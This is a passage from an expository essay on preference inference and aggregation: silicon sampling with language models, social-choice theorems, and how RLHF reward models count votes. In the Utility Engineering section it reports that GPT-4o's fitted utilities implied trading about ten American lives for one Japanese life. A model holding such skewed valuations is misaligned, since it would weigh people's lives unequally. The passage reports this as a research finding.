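| Nothing at all | By a fixed habit |

More observations can't distinguish the three descriptions, since all three predict the same behaviour in every situation, including situations that never arise. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as a scientist normally would, doesn't help either.

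They measure the complexity of a description by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Suppose a program produces the true pair of her real wants and real biases. Adding a few lines that run the planner on the wants gives a program for her behaviour, and a few more lines then produce any row of the table. For the first row, those lines assign a reward of 1 to whatever she does in each situation and 0 to everything else. The absurd descriptions are therefore at most a small fixed amount longer than the true one. They may well be shorter, because the true description has to specify which parts of her behaviour come from preferences and which from errors, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information.

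The usual reply is that nobody interprets other people from behaviour and simplicity alone. Lewis's principles of rationalization and charity, for example, would rule out a resident who wants the opposite of everything she does. Modest assumptions about human psychology may be enough to infer what she wants. If people prefer £20 to £10, and the order of options affects them similarly across choices, an experimenter could offer the resident both sums in varying order, see how often she takes the smaller one because it came first, and allow for that tendency when reading her form. In 2019 Rohin Shah and colleagues tried a related approach with simulated agents that had built-in biases. They assumed either that they knew what the agents wanted in some tasks, or that the agents were close to rational. These assumptions let them learn something about the biases, but errors in the learned model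 of planning limited the benefit.

Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assumptions can solve the problem, but call them *normative* because they can't come from the observations. So the dispute is about how modest the necessary assumptions are. Hardly anyone would object to the one about £20. But a resident might oppose housing on the rail yard because she likes the town as it is. Two analysts could predict her vote equally well, yet one may treat her preference as status quo bias and remove it, while the other treats it as attachment to a place and counts it in full.

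The theorem applies to preference purification, which has to decide which influences on a vote are mistakes. A platform that claims only to predict votes is unaffected, because every row of the table predicts the same votes.

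## Using language models in place of respondents

A platform that fills in missing votes has at least a few votes from each participant to work from, but the neighbour who never wrote to the council has provided nothing. To include him, the program could describe him to a language model and have the model complete the form in his place. Researchers call this *silicon sampling*. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that survey firms such as Qualtrics have begun to offer panels of simulated respondents.

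The usual procedure has five steps:

1. The program writes a *persona*, a short description of a person, with details from a census or from a real survey respondent. The neighbour might become a 58-year-old man who rents a flat, left school at 16 and usually votes for the left.
2. A prompt tells the model to answer as this person and gives it a survey question with its options.
3. The program runs the prompt many times and counts the answers, or has the model state a probability for each option.
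4. The program weights each type of person by its share of the population.
5. Researchers compare the result with the answers of real people to the same question.

The fourth step can decide the outcome. Suppose 70% of the simulated under-40s support the park, and 40% of the simulated older residents do. If the program created equal numbers of each, total support would be 55%. But if only 30% of the town is under 40, the total should be 0.3 × 70 + 0.7 × 40 = 49%, short of a majority.

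For the fifth step, researchers can compare simulated totals with real ones, compare each simulated person's answers with those of the real person behind the persona, or compare how answers combine within a person. Simulations have done best on totals.

### From GPT-3 to two-hour interviews

Lisa Argyle and colleagues introduced the method in *Out of One, Many* (2023). They gave GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, the backgrounds of people who had answered the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running election survey. Ma and colleagues note that the simulated respondents had, on average, a 39.1% probability of voting for Mitt Romney in 2012, compared with 40.4% in the real survey.

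Criticism followed quickly. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Shibani Santurkar and colleagues compared models' answers to 1,498 poll questions with those of the American public and found that they resembled some groups' answers much more than others'. In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), James Bisbee and colleagues found that every average in their simulated version of ANES fell within one standard deviation of the real one (a measure of how far answers typically lie from their average). This is a lenient test, because one standard deviation is 50 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits the public evenly. The simulated answers also varied less than the real ones, and often showed different relationships between people's backgrounds and their opinions.

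Joon Sung Park and colleagues tried to give the model more to work with. For *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), they interviewed each participant for two hours and used the transcript, instead of a few demographic details, to simulate that person's answers to the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running survey of American attitudes. They reported a *normalised accuracy* of 85%, which takes into account that people don't always repeat their own answers:

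normalised accuracy = model's accuracy ÷ person's consistency with herself

If people repeat 80% of their answers when they retake the survey, and the model matches 68% of their answers, the score is 68 ÷ 80 = 85%. Dividing by 80% is meant to avoid penalizing the model for missing answers that people wouldn't give twice.

But dividing a model's accuracy by the rate at which people repeat their own answers also raises its score where people have no settled view. Suppose a resident answers a yes-or-no question by tossing a coin. She repeats her answer half the time, and any guess about it is right half the time, so the model scores 100%. The score can also exceed 100%. The resident with ten conflicting considerations, who favours the park two times in three, repeats her answer about 56% of the time. A model that always predicts "park" for her is right 67% of the time, so it scores 120%. A high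 score can therefore mean either that the model predicts firm opinions well or that few people had firm opinions.

The score also needs a baseline. If guessing the most common answer to each question were right 60% of the time, it would score 75% in the first example, and the interviews would have added ten percentage points.

### Comparing the models with a lookup table

Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, tested four models against baselines of this kind. The models were Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and versions of Llama with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used 10 questions from the GSS and 16 from the World Values Survey, covering 63 countries. Their main baseline was a lookup table. Given someone's age, sex, education and other details, it returns the most common answer among real people with the same details, or among a broader group if too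 few match. They built the table from half the respondents and tested it on the other half.

On the American questions, the lookup table correctly predicted 58.9% of individual answers. The best language model result tied with it, and the smallest language model reached only about 50%. Logistic regression, a standard statistical model, reached 62.2%. On the international questions, the table was right 38.8% of the time, and the language models were right between 17% and 28% of the time.

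The international result makes the models look worse than they are, because many of those questions use a ten-point scale, where answering 7 instead of 8 counts as completely wrong. When Chen and colleagues measured the average distance from the true answer, the gap was much smaller: the three larger models missed by about 1.85 points and the lookup table by 1.74. The table also had an advantage that the council wouldn't have, because it contained thousands of real answers to the same questions. If someone has already run the survey, the models seem to add nothing about individuals. Without a survey, the council would have neither a lookup table nor a way to check the model.

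A model might do better if it knew some of a person's opinions. In *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer*, Ku, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with a telephone survey of 1,206 people after Taiwan's election in January 2024. They gave three language models a respondent's demographic details and answers to 28 questions, and had each model predict the respondent's answers to 14 others. The prompt also included the overall distribution of answers to each question.

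| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Most common answer to each question | 46.6% |
| Statistical model using demographics only | 47.0% |
| Gemma3 27B | 47.6% |
| gpt-oss 120B | 51.3% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 52.1% |
| Random forest using demographics and the 28 answers | 58.3% |

The random forest, which combines many decision trees, was trained on about 960 other respondents, whereas the language models were given no other individual's answers. Ku and colleagues reasonably consider it an achievement that the best language model came within about six points of the random forest. But the prompt included how popular each answer was, so the models could have scored 46.6% without using any information about the respondent. Her details and 28 of her opinions added at most 5.5 points.

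The models did best on questions where party loyalty largely determines the answer, such as which party would most improve welfare (67%). They did worst at predicting where respondents placed themselves between independence and unification with China, the central division in Taiwanese politics, averaging 23% compared with 56% for the random forest. The eleven-point scale makes exact matches difficult, but the random forest was predicting answers on the same scale.

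The second row of the table may matter most for the neighbour who never wrote in, because the council has only his demographic details. Having those details alone was barely better than knowing nothing about a respondent.

### Why simulated people agree too much

Simulated respondents tend to give more similar answers than real ones, a problem known as *variance collapse*. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (Lam, Voo and Ma, 2026) shows how severe this can be even with a recent model. The study used GPT-5.4, which OpenAI released in March 2026, to simulate each of the 2,012 Singaporeans in the World Values Survey 30 times. Each persona included 14 details, such as religion, job and the language spoken at home. The 27 questions covered the effects of immigration and whether various acts are ever justifiable.

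The "superiority" in the title refers to the method of asking. Putting all the questions in one prompt took 3 seconds per simulated person instead of 20, cost half as much and was generally at least as accurate as asking them in separate batches. Neither method came close to replacing the survey. The simulated averages were off by about 0.4 standard deviations, which Lam and colleagues call moderately faithful, but this is a large error by polling standards. On a yes-or-no question, an error of that size could make a 50–50 split look like 70–30.

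The simulated answers matched the real spread much less well. On average, their standard deviation was less than a quarter of the real one. On eight of the 27 questions, every simulated person gave the same answer. All of them said, for example, that claiming government benefits to which one isn't entitled is never justifiable, scoring it 1 out of 10, while the real average was 2.5. Some of the missing variation may have been error, since a few real respondents who seemed to excuse theft or terrorism had probably misread the scale. Misreading is less likely to explain the average of 2.5 on the benefits question.

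A simulated average can be accurate even when the simulated answers are distributed very differently from the real ones. Singaporeans were asked whether immigration leads to social conflict, on a scale from 0 to 2 with "hard to say" in the middle. The real average was 0.89 and the simulated average was 0.91, one of the closest matches. But the spread of the real answers implies that about three-quarters of Singaporeans took one side or the other, whereas nearly all the simulated respondents chose "hard to say".

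The method did better on whether homosexuality is justifiable, where it preserved about two-thirds of the spread. Lam and colleagues suggest that the model represents this as the one moral issue that openly divides Singapore. If so, the model may reproduce disagreement mainly on issues where it is already well known, which would not help with a question about a disused rail yard.

Part of the collapse comes from the task itself, because predicting each person's most likely answer exaggerates agreement with any method, as it does with missing votes. In the Taiwanese study, the random forest's predictions had 72% of the real spread, while those of the two more accurate language models had about 85%.

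Safety training doesn't seem to be the general cause either. Ku and colleagues repeated their test with altered versions of the models that no longer refused requests. One model's answers became slightly more varied, but the other two models' answers became less varied.

The same process can make groups look further apart than they are. Suppose 55% of homeowners and 45% of tenants support the park. If a model gives everyone the most common answer in their group, every simulated homeowner supports it and every simulated tenant opposes it, so the gap grows from 10 percentage points to 100. If the two groups are the same size, housing status goes from explaining 1% of the variation in answers to explaining all of it.

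Chen and colleagues found this exaggeration throughout their data. Political views explained about 1.5% of the variation in real Americans' confidence in banks, but up to 67% in the simulated answers. Real respondents with different levels of education differed by less than 5 points on whether government or individuals should be responsible for providing for people, while simulated respondents differed by 74. The exaggeration persisted when the models gave probabilities, which could have reflected disagreement within a group, so the single-answer format probably isn't the whole explanation. Using a larger model didn't fix the problem either, as Sonnet 4.6 exaggerated more than the smaller Haiku 4.5.

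Both distortions would harm the rail yard consultation. The council might conclude that tenants and homeowners are bitterly opposed and that the members of each group agree with one another, when most of the disagreement is within each group.

### Simulated people who resemble nobody

A language model can get the total right on every question and still get wrong which views go together in the same person. Suppose half the town wants trees but not homes, and the other half wants the reverse. A model could generate one half who want both and another half who want neither. It would correctly report 50% support for each, though no resident holds either pair of views. This matters whenever the council does more than count one question at a time. For instance, the rule that drops the least popular plan and transfers its votes requires each person's whole ranking.

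Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, measured this problem with 100 questions from the American part of the World Values Survey and another 100 from the 2024 ANES. They treated each person as a list of 100 answers. For each real person, they found the simulated person whose list was closest, and took the distance that 95% of real people fell within. They then divided it by the same distance measured between real people:

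respondent coverage gap = distance from real people to simulated people ÷ distance from real people to other real people

A score of 1 means the simulated people are as close to the real ones as another human sample would be. When Kumagae and Kaneko replaced the simulated samples with human ones, the average score was 1.00 on both surveys, so the measure works as intended.

The study tested six language models and several statistical baselines, two of which appear here. The simpler one draws each answer independently, using only the real totals for that question. The other, called a *copula*, also preserves the correlation between answers to each pair of questions.

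| | World Values Survey | ANES |
|---|---|---|
| Another human sample | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Copula | 1.04 | 1.09 |
| Independent answers | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| Six language models | 1.20 to 1.28 | 1.28 to 1.37 |

All six language models did worse than a method that treats a person's views on abortion and religion as unrelated. On data from the American National Election Studies (ANES), three of the models generated respondents unlike anyone in the survey, while the other three generated only typical profiles and left out less common ones.

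The comparison favours the baselines, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted them to the same people whose answers were being matched. When they adjusted the models' answers so that every total was correct, the models did better on both surveys than the baseline of independent answers, but not better than the copula. So the models contain some information about which opinions go together, which their errors in the totals had hidden.

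Most of the tested models were small or cheap and did little or no reasoning before each answer. Results tended to improve with more reasoning, larger models such as GPT-5.4, and a full record of the simulated person's earlier answers. A few combinations of these matched or slightly beat the independent answers, but none beat the copula. Generating more simulated people improved results only slowly. Even with 10,000 simulated people for every 100 real ones, the three models tested at that scale scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the World Values Survey, worse than the 1.00 for independent answers.

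### When a weighted set of agents can represent a population

In *Prompts to Proxies*, Wang, Khoo and Wang (2025) generate a varied pool of *agents*, which are language-model prompts with different invented outlooks. They weight the agents so that the pool as a whole reproduces a population's known answers, without trying to match simulated people to real ones. They also state a condition for when the pool can reproduce those answers.

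Write p for a person's preference and h(p) for the list of answers she gives. If people with preference pᵢ make up a share wᵢ of the population, its totals are

r = w₁h(p₁) + w₂h(p₂) + …

The agents also produce lists of answers, which the program can average with any weights. Wang and colleagues call the population's preferences *revealed-learnable* if every weighted average of possible human answer lists is a weighted average of lists the agents can produce. This means that the *convex hull* of the agents' lists (the set of all their weighted averages) contains the convex hull of the human lists.

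Suppose one agent agrees that the yard needs trees but not that the town is short of homes, and a second agent answers the opposite way. However the program weights them, support for the two statements will add up to 100%. It therefore cannot match a town where 60% agree with each statement, because that total is 120%. Adding a third agent that agrees with both makes a match possible, since weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give 60% support for each statement.

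To match a single town, the agents only need a hull that contains that town's totals. But agents that meet this condition may not resemble the townspeople. In the real town, 60% might agree with both statements and 40% with neither, which gives the same totals. If the council then asked whether it should build anything on the site, 40% of residents might say no, and none of the three agents represents them. Wang and colleagues note that more than one set of agents may fit a population, and sets that give the same totals on the known questions can give different ones on the next.

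Wang and colleagues tested the method on 14 surveys from the Pew Research Center's American Trends Panel. They used 70% of the questions to fit the weights and another 15% to tune the method, then predicted the totals for the rest. The average squared error was 0.014, or a typical miss of about 12 percentage points for each answer option. Personas based on census data had an error of 0.029, or about 17 points, even though they were weighted in the same way. The method cost about 80 cents per survey.

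Much of the accuracy comes from the human data used to set the weights. In one survey, replacing the fitted weights with a plain average raised the squared error from 0.009 to 0.033. In a test on Hong Kong, agents written for the United States and reweighted to fit Hong Kong answers did better on average than agents written for Hong Kong. But the Hong Kong agents more often did better on the questions where the two places differed most, which are presumably the most important ones to get right in a survey of Hong Kong.

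For the rail yard, the method would need real answers from the town to set the weights. It could then estimate totals for questions the council forgot to include.

The equations include a preference p, but the condition depends only on the answers h(p). Wang and colleagues assume that people's answers come from preferences, but their results don't require people to be rational or consistent. The mathematics would be the same even if every resident made up her answers on the spot.

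### Asking a model what it prefers

A simpler method is to ask a language model directly, without a persona, which of two outcomes it prefers. Because the model learned from text by millions of people, one might take its answer as an estimate of what humanity wants.

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues developed an elaborate way of measuring such choices in *Utility Engineering* (2025), although they were looking for dangerous values in AI systems rather than a substitute for surveys. They repeatedly asked models to choose between pairs of outcomes, and fitted a *Thurstonian* model to the choices. In it, each outcome x has a utility that varies from one choice to the next around an average μ(x), with a variance σ²(x). The probability of choosing x over y is

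Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ converts a distance on the bell curve into a probability. The choices of larger models fitted this pattern better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that coherent values emerge as models grow.

But coherence doesn't make a model's values representative. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, a rate that few people in either country would endorse.

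To replace such values with more defensible ones, Mazeika and colleagues simulated a *citizens' assembly*, a body of randomly chosen people who discuss a public question and make recommendations. A language model played citizens with profiles based on American census data, and the experimenters trained a smaller model to make the choices that the simulated assembly favoured. They reported that this reduced the smaller model's political bias, and that the change carried over to new choices.

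The experiment shows that developers can move a model's choices towards a chosen target, but not that the target was what Americans want, because the assembly was itself a silicon sample. If its members were too similar within each group and too different between groups, training would have passed those errors on. Members of a real assembly can also change their minds, or object that the question leaves out the option they want. Simulated members can generate such statements, but only a comparison with real assemblies would show whether they do so at the same points.

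*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) questions whether even one model has a single ranking. Chawla, Thompson and Young gave seven models every pair from each of four lists of 50 items. Depending on the list, the models had to choose the funnier joke, the person a runaway car should hit, the larger American city or the isotope with the longer half-life. They varied the wording, order and labels so that these couldn't account for the results.

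Their test uses a condition called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If a model chooses A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it should choose A over C at least as often as the larger of those two rates. Any single ranking satisfies this condition if each item's score has the same kind of random noise, but a mixture of rankings may not. Suppose a model follows the ranking A, B, C in 60% of its choices and B, C, A in the other 40%. It chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C every time, so the condition requires it to choose A over C every time, but it does so only 60% of the time.

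The models violated the condition by more than chance would explain on all four lists. For example, gpt-oss-20b chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete. Chawla and colleagues therefore fitted a model with several weighted rankings and an allowance for random choices. They report that it predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did.

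This doesn't refute Mazeika and colleagues as directly as it might seem, because their model lets the amount of noise differ between outcomes. Suppose A, B and C have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, with standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 4. By their formula, A beats B 92% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, but A beats C only 69% of the time. So the condition can fail even with a single set of averages. But uneven noise can't produce a cycle like the one with the athlete, the executive and the old woman, because the outcome with the higher average always wins more than half the time.

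Chawla and colleagues suggest that each ranking represents a separate system of values, absorbed from the many people who wrote the training text and rated the model's answers. Their own results make this doubtful as a general explanation, because four of the seven models also needed the equivalent of two or more rankings for the populations of cities, where values have no obvious role. Patchy knowledge or inconsistent reasoning may produce the same pattern.

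Even if the rankings are values, their weights might not match the shares of people who hold them. On the runaway-car dilemmas, the effective number of rankings ranged from 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B to 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B, compared with 2.6 for human participants' choices. At most one of these models could have the right mixture, and choosing among them would require the human survey that the models were supposed to replace.

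### What an accurate simulation would show

Better models may overcome many of these failures. Suppose one simulated a population so well that nobody could distinguish its answers from a real survey's. Given Tversky and Kahneman's epidemic problem, most of its answers would favor the certain option when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but the gamble when they were described as deaths. The model would have to reproduce this reversal to be accurate, so anyone who wanted to know what the public *really* prefers would still face two conflicting answers.

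Matching a survey, like matching held-out votes, therefore shows that a model can predict answers. This supports claim 1 only if the answers report preferences that people already had. Predicting someone's answers from her other answers, as in the Taiwanese study, is somewhat better evidence, since it suggests that a lasting outlook connects them. But as with the ratings on Community Notes, a lasting outlook may not determine a particular choice.

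A failed simulation is equally poor evidence against claim 1. Ma and colleagues had three models simulate the musical tastes of 9,249 Americans, 60 times each. The simulated people liked too many genres, combined them in unrealistic ways and followed stereotypes of race and gender. Yet musical taste is one of the preferences people exercise most often, and many of those Americans surely knew whether they liked country music before they took the survey.

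An accurate simulation could still help the council test its form by showing cheaply whether a change of wording or order is likely to matter. Current models are unreliable even for this. When Chen and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the two Claude models changed about 10% of their answers on the American questions and between 14% and 23% on the international ones. Repeating the same prompt changed only 1% to 3% of answers on the American questions. People are also sensitive to order, but these figures don't show that they would change the same answers. The council would still have to send both versions of the form to residents to find out how much the order of the plans matters in this town.

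## Whether individual preferences determine a collective one

Suppose claims 1 to 3 hold without exception. Seven residents each had a ranking of the plans before anyone asked, gave the same ranking on every form, and had it recorded perfectly by the council's program. Write a for the sports hall, b for the park and c for the housing:

| Residents | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
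| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

Plurality, which counts only first choices, elects a with four votes. Comparing the plans two at a time also favours a, which beats both b and c by 4 to 3. The *Borda count* gives each plan two points for a first place, one for a second and none for a third. Plan a gets 8 points, b gets 9 (4 × 1 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1) and c gets 4, so b wins.

The rules can disagree even when one plan has a majority of first choices. No plan had one in the earlier example with 100 residents, but a has one here. One can argue for a because most residents like it best, or for b because nobody ranks it last, while three of the seven rank a last. Suppose a first place is worth one point, a last place zero, and a second place s, a value the ballots don't determine. Then a scores 4 and b scores 2 + 5s, so b wins whenever s is above 0.4.

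### Majorities that form a cycle

The Marquis de Condorcet, a contemporary of Borda, preferred to compare options in pairs. An option that beats each of the others this way is now called a *Condorcet winner*, and a is one in the example. Condorcet also found that there may be no such option. Take three residents:

| Resident | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | a | b | c |
| Ben | b | c | a |
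| Chloe | c | a | b |

Ana and Chloe prefer a to b, Ana and Ben prefer b to c, and Ben and Chloe prefer c to a. Each resident has a transitive ranking, but the majority's preferences form a cycle. If the council holds a vote between two plans and then a vote between the winner and the remaining plan, the plan that enters last always wins, so whoever sets the order of votes chooses the plan.

### Arrow's theorem

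Kenneth Arrow asked in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) whether a better rule could avoid such trouble. Take a finite group of people and at least three options. A rule receives everyone's ranking and returns a ranking for the group. Write x ≻ᵢ y if person i ranks x above y, and x ≻ y if the group's ranking does. In the version that textbooks now use, the rule should meet four conditions:

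- *Unrestricted domain*: it returns a complete and transitive ranking for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- *Pareto*: if x ≻ᵢ y for every person i, then x ≻ y.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: if every person ranks x and y the same way in two sets of ballots, then the group ranks x and y the same way in both.
- *No dictator*: there is no person i such that x ≻ᵢ y guarantees x ≻ y for every pair of options, whatever anyone else thinks.

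Arrow's theorem is that no rule meets all four.

A group is *decisive* if, for every pair of options x and y, the collective ranking puts x above y whenever all its members do. By the Pareto condition, the whole population is decisive. The proof then shows that any decisive group of two or more people contains a smaller decisive group, and repeats this step until one person is left.

The proof begins with the lemma that a group is decisive on every pair if it can get x above y when everyone else disagrees. Suppose the members rank x, y, z in that order, and everyone else puts y above both x and z. The group secures x ≻ y, the Pareto condition gives y ≻ z, and transitivity gives x ≻ z. Because the outsiders could have ranked x and z either way, independence implies that the group's preference for x over z prevails whatever the others think. The same reasoning extends the group's control to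 the remaining pairs.

Now split a decisive group into two parts, L and M, and give people these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | x | y | z |
| M | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

This is Condorcet's cycle again. L and M together are decisive and both rank y above z, so y ≻ z. If the collective ranking also has x ≻ z, then L is decisive by the lemma, because only L ranks x above z. Otherwise z is at least as high as x, so y ≻ x by transitivity. Only M ranks y above x, so M is decisive. Either way, a smaller group is decisive, and repeating the argument eventually leaves a single decisive person, who is a dictator.

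Every rule violates at least one of the conditions. Pairwise majority violates transitivity, as the cycle showed, and the Borda count violates independence. If the council withdrew the housing plan, no resident would change her mind about the sports hall and the park, but the Borda count would then elect the sports hall by four points to three.

Stanford's textbook chapter describes a weaker form of independence that the Borda count does meet. It lets the result for two options depend on how many others each person ranks between them. The two residents who rank b, c, a put the housing between the park and the sports hall, so the Borda count gives their preference for the park over the sports hall more weight, as if they cared more about the difference. That's a reasonable guess, but the number of options in between depends on what the council listed. If the council added a second, nearly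 identical housing plan and every resident ranked it just below the first, the park's lead would grow from one point to three.

### How a reward model counts votes

Developers of AI systems face the same choice when they train a reward model on comparisons from people who disagree. The usual method is to fit a *Bradley–Terry* model, which gives each option x a score r(x) and assumes that x beats y with probability

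1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y)))

The program picks the scores that make the observed comparisons most likely. When every pair is sampled equally often, these scores make each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. An option with a higher score has more predicted wins, so the scores rank the options by their share of wins, which is the Borda ranking.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved this for unlimited data and a model free to give each option any score. Applied to the seven residents, the method gives scores of about 1.02 for b, 0.82 for a and 0 for c. The fitted model compares with the ballots as follows:

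| | Residents who agree | Fitted model |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 57.1% | 44.9% |
| a over c | 57.1% | 69.4% |
| b over c | 85.7% | 73.5% |

The model ranks the first pair in the wrong order, and more data wouldn't help, because no three scores fit all three percentages. A system trained to maximise this reward would choose b, although a majority prefers a.

The result also depends on which comparisons the developers collect. If annotators compare a with b more than twice as often as they compare either with c, errors on that pair count for more and a ranks first. A seemingly routine choice about data collection therefore changes the winner without any change in the annotators' views.

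Annotators can also change the winner by misreporting their preferences. If two of the four who favour a claimed to rank b last, b would drop to 7 points and a would win with 8. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that this known weakness of Borda carries over to RLHF.

Preference judgments can conflict because they use different criteria, even if the raters don't disagree with each other. Siththaranjan and colleagues used a dataset in which raters had judged some pairs of chatbot responses by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful reply. A model trained only on the harmlessness judgments scored the harmful reply higher for 3.7% of prompts, compared with 52.4% for one trained only on helpfulness and 25.1% for one trained on both. They then had a model estimate a range of possible scores for each response,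 and judged responses by the bottom of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. Because the range preserved information about the disagreement, they could choose to resolve it cautiously.

### When a model overrules everyone

The Borda count at least respects unanimity. If every annotator prefers x to y, x gets more points. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) showed that reward models can violate even unanimity. A practical reward model has to score responses that nobody has compared, so it calculates the score from a response's features. The paper studied the case where the score is a weighted sum of those features and each annotator's ranking also comes from such a sum.

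They considered rules that choose the weights by minimising a total loss. For each voter who ranks x above y, the rule adds ℓ(r(y) − r(x)), where ℓ is a fixed function. Their theorem covers every ℓ that somewhere falls below ℓ(0) and is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. The Bradley–Terry loss, ln(1 + eᵗ), is one of these. All such rules fail two conditions:

- *Pareto optimality*: if every voter ranks x above y, so does the result.
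- *Pairwise majority consistency*: if the majority's preferences on all pairs form a ranking that some set of weights can produce, the result is that ranking.

How could fitting a model to people's comparisons contradict all of them? Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, give a small example with one voter. Say she values a response at half its first feature plus all of its second:

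| Response | First feature | Second feature | Her value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| y | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| z | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The only voter ranks x first, y second and z third. If the squares of the model's two weights must add up to 1, the best fit puts almost all the weight on the first feature, because that separates x clearly from the other two. Response y then scores about −0.01 and z scores 0, so the model ranks z above y, contradicting the voter. With several voters, the limit doesn't have to be imposed, because disagreement has much the same effect. When voters disagree about a pair, a large gap in scores in either direction fits some of them badly, which keeps the weights small.

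Pareto optimality and majority consistency can still fail under more flexible models. Hollender and Kraiczy proved this for scores that are polynomials of any fixed degree, even with two features and three voters. They also showed that Pareto optimality can fail for simple neural networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and suitably bounded weights. For weighted sums, Pareto optimality does hold under further assumptions when the comparisons cover all directions in the feature space evenly and the compared responses are always equally far apart, but majority consistency can fail even then.

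Ge and colleagues proposed a different rule. It fills the places in the ranking from the top, each time taking the response that beats the most others by majority, among those that some set of weights could put there without contradicting a unanimous preference. The rule meets both conditions, but it relies on the assumption that every voter's ranking comes from a weighted sum. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop that assumption and add a separate correction to each response's score, keeping the total correction as small as possible. This always works for responses in the dataset, but a new response has no correction. Their method for choosing weights that can score new responses reduced violations by 16% on one real dataset, compared with Bradley–Terry. (They also note that the proof by Ge and colleagues contains an incorrect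 value, which can be fixed without changing the theorem.)

These theorems show that violations can happen but not that they are common, and Ge and colleagues describe their results as theoretical. In the worked example, the model reverses the voter's ranking of two responses that she values almost equally. Still, a developer can't assume that a reward model will match unanimous preferences just because every training comparison did.

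### How much average satisfaction a rule can lose

A defender of RLHF might not mind these violations if people ended up satisfied on average. But comparisons record only which option somebody prefers, not how much. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps with college applications, and asks users whether they want to see information about grants for poor students. Most users come from richer families and would rather see something else, so the reward model learns to leave the information out, even though the poorer students need it badly. They proved that in general no method can recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons, however many it has. (It can if people's deviations from the average follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option.)

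Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measured how much average utility this could lose. In their model, each user gives every output a utility between 0 and 1, and prefers x to y with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β(u(x) − u(y))). A high β means users' choices reliably follow their utilities. The *distortion* of a method is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, for the worst possible population and with unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

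If each user makes one comparison and there are many outputs, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

If a user choosing between her favourite output (worth 1) and her least favourite (worth 0) picks the least favourite 1% of the time, then β is about 4.6 and D is about 2.34.

Pooled comparisons can fail to distinguish a strong preference held by a few people from a weak preference held by many. Suppose 10.5% of users give one special output a utility of 1 and every other output 0, while the remaining 89.5% give the special output 0 and every other output 0.05. The first group almost always chooses the special output, and the second chooses it slightly less than half the time. These effects cancel, so every output wins half its comparisons against every other. The special output has an average utility of about 0.105 and the others about 0.045, but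 the pooled comparisons don't show which output is special.

*Nash learning from human feedback* (NLHF) looks for a mix of outputs that no other mix would beat in more than half of comparisons, and its distortion is exactly D. The distortion of RLHF is at most D², or about 5.5 in the example. For large β, it is at least roughly β, about twice the minimum.

In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the model they started with. NLHF's guarantee still holds under this constraint, but the distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β. This happens when the scores of two outputs depend mostly on comparisons with a third that the starting model hardly ever produces. The scores then provide little information about which of the two is better, but training has to choose between them. For some ways of selecting which pairs to compare, the distortion of RLHF has no upper limit.

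This is a good argument for using NLHF to guard against the worst case, but it doesn't show that NLHF makes the best choice in every case. In the example of the seven residents, NLHF would choose a, since no other plan beats it. If each resident's utilities were 1, 0.5 and 0 for their first, second and third choices, the average would be 0.57 for a and 0.64 for b, and the Borda count would have made the better choice by choosing b.

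A chatbot can give different people different answers, but a town with only one rail yard has to make one choice for everyone. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, developed a method that achieves the bound D in each of several overlapping groups at once. They tested it by simulating one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF.

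### Adding up utility across people

Distortion compares averages of utility, so it assumes that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's. Amartya Sen showed in *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970) that Arrow's impossibility still holds when people report cardinal utilities instead of rankings, if those utilities cannot be compared between people.

John Harsanyi gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in 1955. Suppose that each person's preferences over gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever every member is. Then, apart from a constant, the group's utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

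W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

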